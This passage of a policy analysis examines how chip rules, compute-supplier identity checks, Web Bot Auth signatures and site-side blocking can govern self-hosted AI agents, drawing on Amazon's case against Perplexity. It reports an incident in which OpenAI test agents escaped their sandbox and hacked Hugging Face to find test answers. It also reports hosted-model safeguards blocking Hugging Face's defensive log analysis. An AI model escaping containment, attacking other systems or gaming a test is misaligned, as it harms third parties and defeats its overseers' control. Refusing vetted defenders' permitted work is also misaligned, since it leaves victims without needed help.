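A simple calculation suggests how much difference that would make. Suppose each new Moonshot model is *L* months behind the best closed model when it comes out, and the next arrives *T* months later. If closed models improve steadily, the gap grows from *L* to *L* + *T* before the next release, and on average it is:

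*L* + *T*/2

If *L* is five months, the average gap is eight months when Moonshot releases a model every six months and 11 months when it releases one every year. The rule would then give operators about three more months, on average, before Moonshot's users caught up with a given capability. The gain would be smaller if another developer published a good model between Moonshot's releases, and larger if the shortage also made each new model weaker.

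Z.ai is also behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the sources in The Business Times blames part of the delay on American developers' safeguards against distillation, or training on another model's answers. If the source is right, operators of closed models can already slow their open-weight competitors without any restriction on chips. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

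The shortage may also encourage developers to build more efficient models. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If chip restrictions lead developers to build and publish smaller models that work as well as larger ones, self-hosting will become cheaper. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that the restrictions may also give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. The US would find it much harder to regulate data centres that use Chinese chips.

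The US rule on remote chip access does not affect models that people have already downloaded. BIS wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but only by the companies the rule covers. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 remain available to everyone else. The rule can delay their successors, which helps if defenders use the time to fix their software, but it does not protect companies that an agent running GLM-5.3 can already break into.

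The rule may even have made those models slightly cheaper to run, because chips that Moonshot cannot rent become available to other customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers as the rule took effect. A change this small over a few weeks could have other causes.

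### What compute suppliers can see

A compute supplier usually knows who pays for a machine, how many chips it has, how long the customer keeps it and how much data goes in and out. It often does not know what the machine is doing, because the customer installs the software and controls the files, and some chips can encrypt the work so that even the supplier cannot read it. This makes it hard for the supplier to tell whether a machine running GLM-5.3 is answering a shop's customers or defrauding them.

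Large numbers of agents are easier to notice. vLLM's suggested starting point for GLM-5.2 is 32 simultaneous requests on a server of eight B200s, which have less memory than B300s. If an eight-chip B300 server handled the same number, each busy agent would cost about $1.80 an hour. Keeping 1,000 agents busy would take 32 servers and cost about $1,840 an hour, or $1.3 million a month. The true cost could be much lower, because a server can handle more agents when requests are short, and most agents spend some of their time waiting. Still, someone who wanted to flood a market with self-hosted agents would probably be a large customer of a compute supplier.

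That customer could divide the order among many suppliers, because separate copies of a model do not need to communicate. It could rent one server from each of 32 companies and run a share of the agents on each server. A single copy of Kimi K3 split across two servers would still need a fast connection between them. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a developer has to keep most of them together. Supplier checks are therefore better suited to detecting the training of a new model than the use of an existing one.

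There are many compute suppliers to choose from. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that, before the rule, Moonshot was looking for NVIDIA chips at smaller European cloud companies. OpenRouter alone listed 131 companies hosting models, though some may rent their chips from the same suppliers.

The US can influence many companies because most want American chips. A data centre that breaks the rule risks losing future supplies, and BIS also threatens import restrictions or tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. If a compute supplier turns a customer away, the government can therefore punish a competitor that accepts them. Model operators mostly lack this backing. The threat is weaker against a supplier that already has all the chips it needs, and it does not apply to someone with a graphics card at home.

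### Proposals for checking customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and the US government has tried several times to bring similar checks to cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training very large models. The AI Diffusion Rule went further a year later. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that in some cases a cloud company should ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, and apply for a licence if necessary. BIS never enforced that rule and repealed it in November 2026.

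Another rule took effect in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider exports of H200s and similar chips to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to use "rigorous" procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

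Congress has considered a more lasting change. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud rental under export controls.

All these measures concern foreign access to chips or the training of models. A government could adapt them to agents by requiring suppliers to verify every customer who rents enough chips to run a large model, and to ask the biggest customers what they are running. The November threshold would be far too high for this purpose, because 95 servers could support about 3,000 busy agents if each server handled 32. A threshold of one server would catch much smaller deployments, but it would also cover university laboratories, small software companies and hospitals that choose open-weight models to keep their records private.

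Privacy is a reason to limit the checks to identity. A supplier that inspected the work on its machines would see information that many customers rent private machines to protect, and its records would attract hackers and governments. On a large scale, this would be the mass monitoring that *Visibility into AI Agents* warned about. Identity checks would reveal much less, and they would make it easier to find the person responsible after an agent did harm. A dissident or journalist might still reasonably object to them.

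How much identity checks would add to the price of renting chips depends on the length of the rental. Suppose a thorough check costs a supplier $50. This would add about 0.1% to the price of renting eight B300s for a month, but nearly double the price of renting them for an hour. Large cloud companies could check a customer once and spread the cost over years of business. Smaller suppliers might lose customers who rent only occasionally to competitors in countries without such a rule, so checks could leave the market with fewer, more powerful companies.

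Evasion is probably the most serious objection. A criminal can use a stolen identity or a front company, and a Chinese developer might rent through a firm whose owners are hard to trace. BIS demands information about indirect ownership to try to prevent this. Someone who wants only one server can also look for a supplier that does not check, or pay a verified customer for access. Like operators' bans, the checks would probably deter more opportunists than determined criminals, but opportunists may account for most attempts.

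Suppliers may be more useful after something has gone wrong. A bank that sees hundreds of suspicious logins from one network address can complain to the company that owns the address, and that company can turn off the machine without inspecting its customer's work. The agent's owner could then rent another server and download the half-byte version of GLM-5.2 in about an hour over a one-gigabit connection. A supplier that had verified the owner's identity could at least refuse to rent to them again and warn other suppliers if the law allowed it.

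## Amazon, Hugging Face and the power of receiving sites

A bank that complains to a compute supplier about suspicious logins has already had to deal with the agent behind them. It could also refuse agents at the start, without help from a model operator or compute supplier. The ability of receiving sites to refuse agents is the main reply to the worry that nobody can stop a self-hosted agent. In 2026, Amazon struggled to keep a shopping agent out of its store, and Hugging Face dealt with an intruder whose owner it did not know.

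### Amazon's demand that an agent identify itself

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, describes how the Assistant shops. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

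Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal when the Assistant was active. With such a label, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still admitted people who used Comet by hand. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

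Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA provision Amazon relied on, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and for these Amazon pointed to the many hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) lists Amazon's other complaints, including that the Assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop. Amazon also objected that customers' private account information passed through Perplexity's servers.

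Perplexity argued that the Assistant acts for the user. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. In its appeal, it argued that the agent did the same thing as a person visiting the store in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant navigates the store itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, as Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

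Judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close, but on 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 16 March (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

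### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. The main question was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the closest earlier cases did not settle it. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Chesney had relied on a case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, noted that the court in that case had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity preferred a case about a browser extension that copied what Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Assistant does more than copy.

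Smith therefore turned to the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither. Perplexity is an organisation, but its servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith concluded that the user accesses the store, using the Assistant as a tool. Any real doubt about the wording also had to favour Perplexity, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. Amazon's reading might also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

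Smith kept the ruling narrow and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, or whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because Smith's conclusion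 applied only to the facts then before the court.

For now, Amazon can still block any agent it recognises, as it did with Meta's Muse in September. It can also close the accounts of customers who break its terms. But it cannot yet use hacking law to make Perplexity stop, so if it fails to recognise the Assistant, its remaining option is to punish its own customers, which few shops want to do.

Smith's reasoning also depends on which computer contacts the store. Some agents browse from their operator's data centre, and those operators may find it harder to argue that only the user accessed the store. The ruling therefore gives companies a legal reason to run agents on their customers' machines, where stores have more trouble telling them from people.

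If users hosted their own agents, Amazon would have no operator like Perplexity to sue. It would lose less than this suggests, because suing Perplexity has not worked so far and Amazon would still know whose account each agent was using.

### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

A user-agent string is only text, and any program can send a false one. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google have drafted for the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces the label with a digital signature. It works like this:

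1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, along with the time and an expiry date. It attaches the signature and the address of the operator's website.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
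4. The site checks that the signature matches the key and the request, and has not expired. A signature made for one shop therefore fails at another, and a stolen one soon stops working.
5. The site now knows which operator's key signed the request, and applies its own policy. It might let the agent read pages but not buy anything, limit how fast it works, charge it or refuse it.

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent in this way. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for many websites, can check the signatures for those sites. Visa built its system for recognising shopping agents on the same method, so a payment company can also screen agents. Amazon's cloud division supports it too, in the browser it rents to agent developers and in the firewall it sells to websites.

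Like a signed agent card in A2A, a signature proves only that the sender had a particular key. It does not identify the model, the user or the purpose. Someone with a self-hosted agent and a website can publish a key and sign requests just as OpenAI does. An honest hobbyist could build a good reputation this way, but a criminal whose key was blocked could replace it within hours. A site can avoid this problem by admitting only keys it already trusts, but that also shuts out every newcomer.

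The larger limitation is that agents sign their requests only if their owners want them to. People's browsers do not normally sign requests, so a missing signature does not show that a visitor is an agent. An agent that controls an ordinary browser and sends no signature looks much like a customer.

The Amazon dispute shows why an owner might prefer that. Perplexity could easily have labelled the Assistant, but Amazon wanted the label so that it could block the Assistant. Signing requests would have been harder, because a private key inside a browser that anyone can download would not stay secret. Perplexity would have had to sign requests on its own servers or give each copy of Comet its own key. It had little reason to do either for Amazon, which had already refused the Assistant access. Signing makes more sense at sites that treat signed agents better than unknown visitors, for example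 by letting them skip CAPTCHAs.

### Catching the agents that do not sign

A site that wants to exclude unsigned agents has to guess from behaviour, such as how fast a visitor clicks, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Let *a* be the share of visits that come from unwanted agents, *d* the share of those visits that the site's filter catches, and *f* the share of human visits that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked visits that come from people is then:

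(1 − *a*)*f* / [(1 − *a*)*f* + *ad*]

Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day and agents make 1% of them. Its filter catches 95% of the agents and wrongly blocks 1% of the people. The filter blocks 9,500 agent visits and 9,900 human visits, so slightly more than half of the blocked visits are human. If agents make 20% of the visits, the filter blocks 190,000 agent visits and 8,000 human visits, and only about 4% of those blocked are human. These numbers are invented, but they show why strict filtering is hard to justify while unwanted agents are rare. Even when agents are common, the shop still loses thousands of human visits a day.

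Filters are also likely to become less accurate as agents get better at using websites the way people do. The Assistant is especially hard to filter because it works in the customer's own browser, on the customer's own computer. A site can rely less on guesswork by requiring a login for anything valuable, but a login doesn't show whether the customer or an agent is clicking.

A stolen or exposed login doesn't even identify the right customer. This was part of Hugging Face's problem in July, when the intruders used real users' credentials.

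### How Hugging Face found out who the intruder was

During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the models to attack another company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It had told law enforcement, but could not say which model was responsible, or whether it was an open-weight model or a closed one with its safeguards defeated.

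According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to unusual activity by agents in one of its tests. They saw no connection to Hugging Face until the following day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

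*The Agents are Escaping*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, says OpenAI took ten days to come forward. That is roughly right if the count starts on 11 July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of its announcement, so it went about a week at most without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it did not know its agents were involved until 20 July, although the post's order of events could suggest that it kept quiet until Hugging Face went to the authorities. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

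Tracing the attack took a week, which is fast, but luck helped a lot. OpenAI was looking for the cause of a separate alert, its agents had not hidden their connection to its servers, and OpenAI chose to tell the victim what it had found.

### What OpenAI could supply

Once Hugging Face knew that OpenAI ran the agents, it could get help from the only company that had the agents' written reasoning as well as a record of their actions. Investigators could use these to study why the agents attacked. OpenAI contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July, which Fortune (2026) describes. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened.

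OpenAI could also stop the agents. It began ending the tests on 19 July and blocked them entirely the next day. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, and had locked away the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another version that had seen little use, which shows that even a developer searching its own computers can take more than a week to find every copy of a model.

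Other victims also benefited. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and promised to directly notify the services' owners, who might otherwise never have found out.

Finally, there was a company to blame, OpenAI, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the models' activity and provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on new defences.

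A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did sue. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, partly under the same California law that Amazon used against Perplexity. LASST argues it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

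Perplexity's successful defence would be of little use to OpenAI, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had sent them to Hugging Face. OpenAI also cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, since Lotz reports that a 2025 California law rules out that defence. It is harder for LASST to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or deliberately avoided knowing, but OpenAI can reply that it had tried to keep the models off the internet and learned of the attack only afterwards.

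### If nobody had come forward

OpenAI warned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that open-source models would soon have comparable abilities. If the same attack had come from an unknown person's self-hosted agent, some of Hugging Face's response would have been the same, but Hugging Face would not have had most of what OpenAI supplied.

| What a victim needs | Who supplied it in July 2026 | With an unknown self-hosted agent |
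|---|---|---|
| An end to the intrusion | Hugging Face | The victim, in the same way |
| Records of what the agent did on the victim's systems | Hugging Face | The victim, if it keeps good logs |
| The agent's instructions and reasoning | OpenAI | Only the owner has them, and can delete them |
| A halt to the agent itself | OpenAI | The owner, or a compute supplier that can identify the machine |
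| Warnings to other victims | OpenAI | Investigators, if they find the other victims |
| Someone to sue or prosecute | OpenAI | Nobody, until investigators find the owner |

A receiving site can therefore protect itself without an operator's help if its security is good enough, but it cannot stop the agent from trying other sites. Hugging Face blocked the intruder in mid-July, but only OpenAI could shut down the models behind it. If a site blocked a self-hosted agent, the agent's owner could send it to another site with notes on what had gone wrong.

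*The Agents are Escaping* predicts that a victim who cannot find the agent's operator will be tempted to blame the model's developer, which could make companies less willing to publish powerful weights. The developer is easier to find, but a court would have to decide whether Z.ai, for instance, caused a break-in that a stranger planned with a copy of GLM-5.3. California's 2025 law applies to developers as well as users, so Z.ai could not simply blame the model, though it could still blame the stranger. As with the developers of Tornado Cash, much might depend on what the company knew and which precautions it took before it gave up control.

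A self-hosted agent given a harmless task could also break into another company's systems along the way without its owner knowing. Even with a security team and monitoring software, OpenAI took about a week to realise what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so a hobbyist running an agent on a rented server might never find out.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The attack also showed that operators can hinder defenders by enforcing their rules strictly. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained the attacker's real commands. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would normally take days. The log and the stolen credentials in it never left the company. TechSpot credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the breach, but Hugging Face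 mentions the model only in connection with the analysis.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An operator can make exceptions for defenders it has vetted, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. A victim that has to apply for such access during an attack may get it too late.

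Few companies could have responded as Hugging Face did. It employs AI specialists, already had automated detection and could run a model that needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. A small online shop has none of these advantages, and an agent's owner can choose which site to attack. The protection that receiving sites provide is therefore weakest at the businesses that would struggle most to recover from an attack.

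### What strict refusal costs

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was partly about money. Jones Day reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more than they came for. An agent that ignores advertisements and buys the cheapest suitable kettle may save the customer money but reduce Amazon's revenue. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025. If it keeps out agents from Perplexity and Meta, customers who want an agent to shop at Amazon may have to use one of Amazon's.

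Amazon told the court that it was protecting customers, since the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith considered this weak evidence of harm, partly because shoppers had chosen to use the Assistant. The security evidence was also weak, since only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon. Smith thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and needlessly limit a new technology.

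Amazon doesn't need to produce such evidence when it blocks an agent by technical means. A bank that refuses unknown agents to prevent fraud and a shop that refuses them to protect its advertising can use the same software. A government that encouraged sites to turn away unapproved agents would therefore also give large sites a respectable reason to exclude competitors. The government could ask these sites to apply the same conditions to their own agents, but a large company can usually write conditions that its own products already meet.

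Several civil liberties and technology groups supported Perplexity. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute jointly filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which, according to the institute, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Browser makers have an interest in the outcome because a shop that could use hacking law to forbid one kind of browser software might try to forbid others, such as programs that block advertisements or compare prices.

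Strict refusal also burdens people with good reasons to use agents. Someone with poor eyesight or limited use of their hands may find a shopping agent much easier to use than a crowded web page. Another person may run an agent at home because they don't want an AI company to see what medicines they buy. If shops admit only agents from a few large operators, that person has to shop without an agent or let one of those operators see their purchases.

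A site can avoid some of these drawbacks by checking actions instead of identifying every agent. A shop could let any visitor search its products but limit how much each account can spend in a day, much like the permissions on an MCP server. For an expensive order, it could ask the account holder to confirm on their phone. This would work whether the agent came from Amazon, Perplexity or a rented computer, and an honest user would lose only a few seconds. It would do less against an owner who wants the agent to commit fraud, because that owner would confirm the order.

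Refusal is also more effective at some sites than at others. A shopper whose agent cannot use Amazon can send it to another store that sells the same product, so each store has a reason to admit agents that its competitors reject. A bank faces much less of this pressure, because an agent can move money out of an account only through the bank that holds it.
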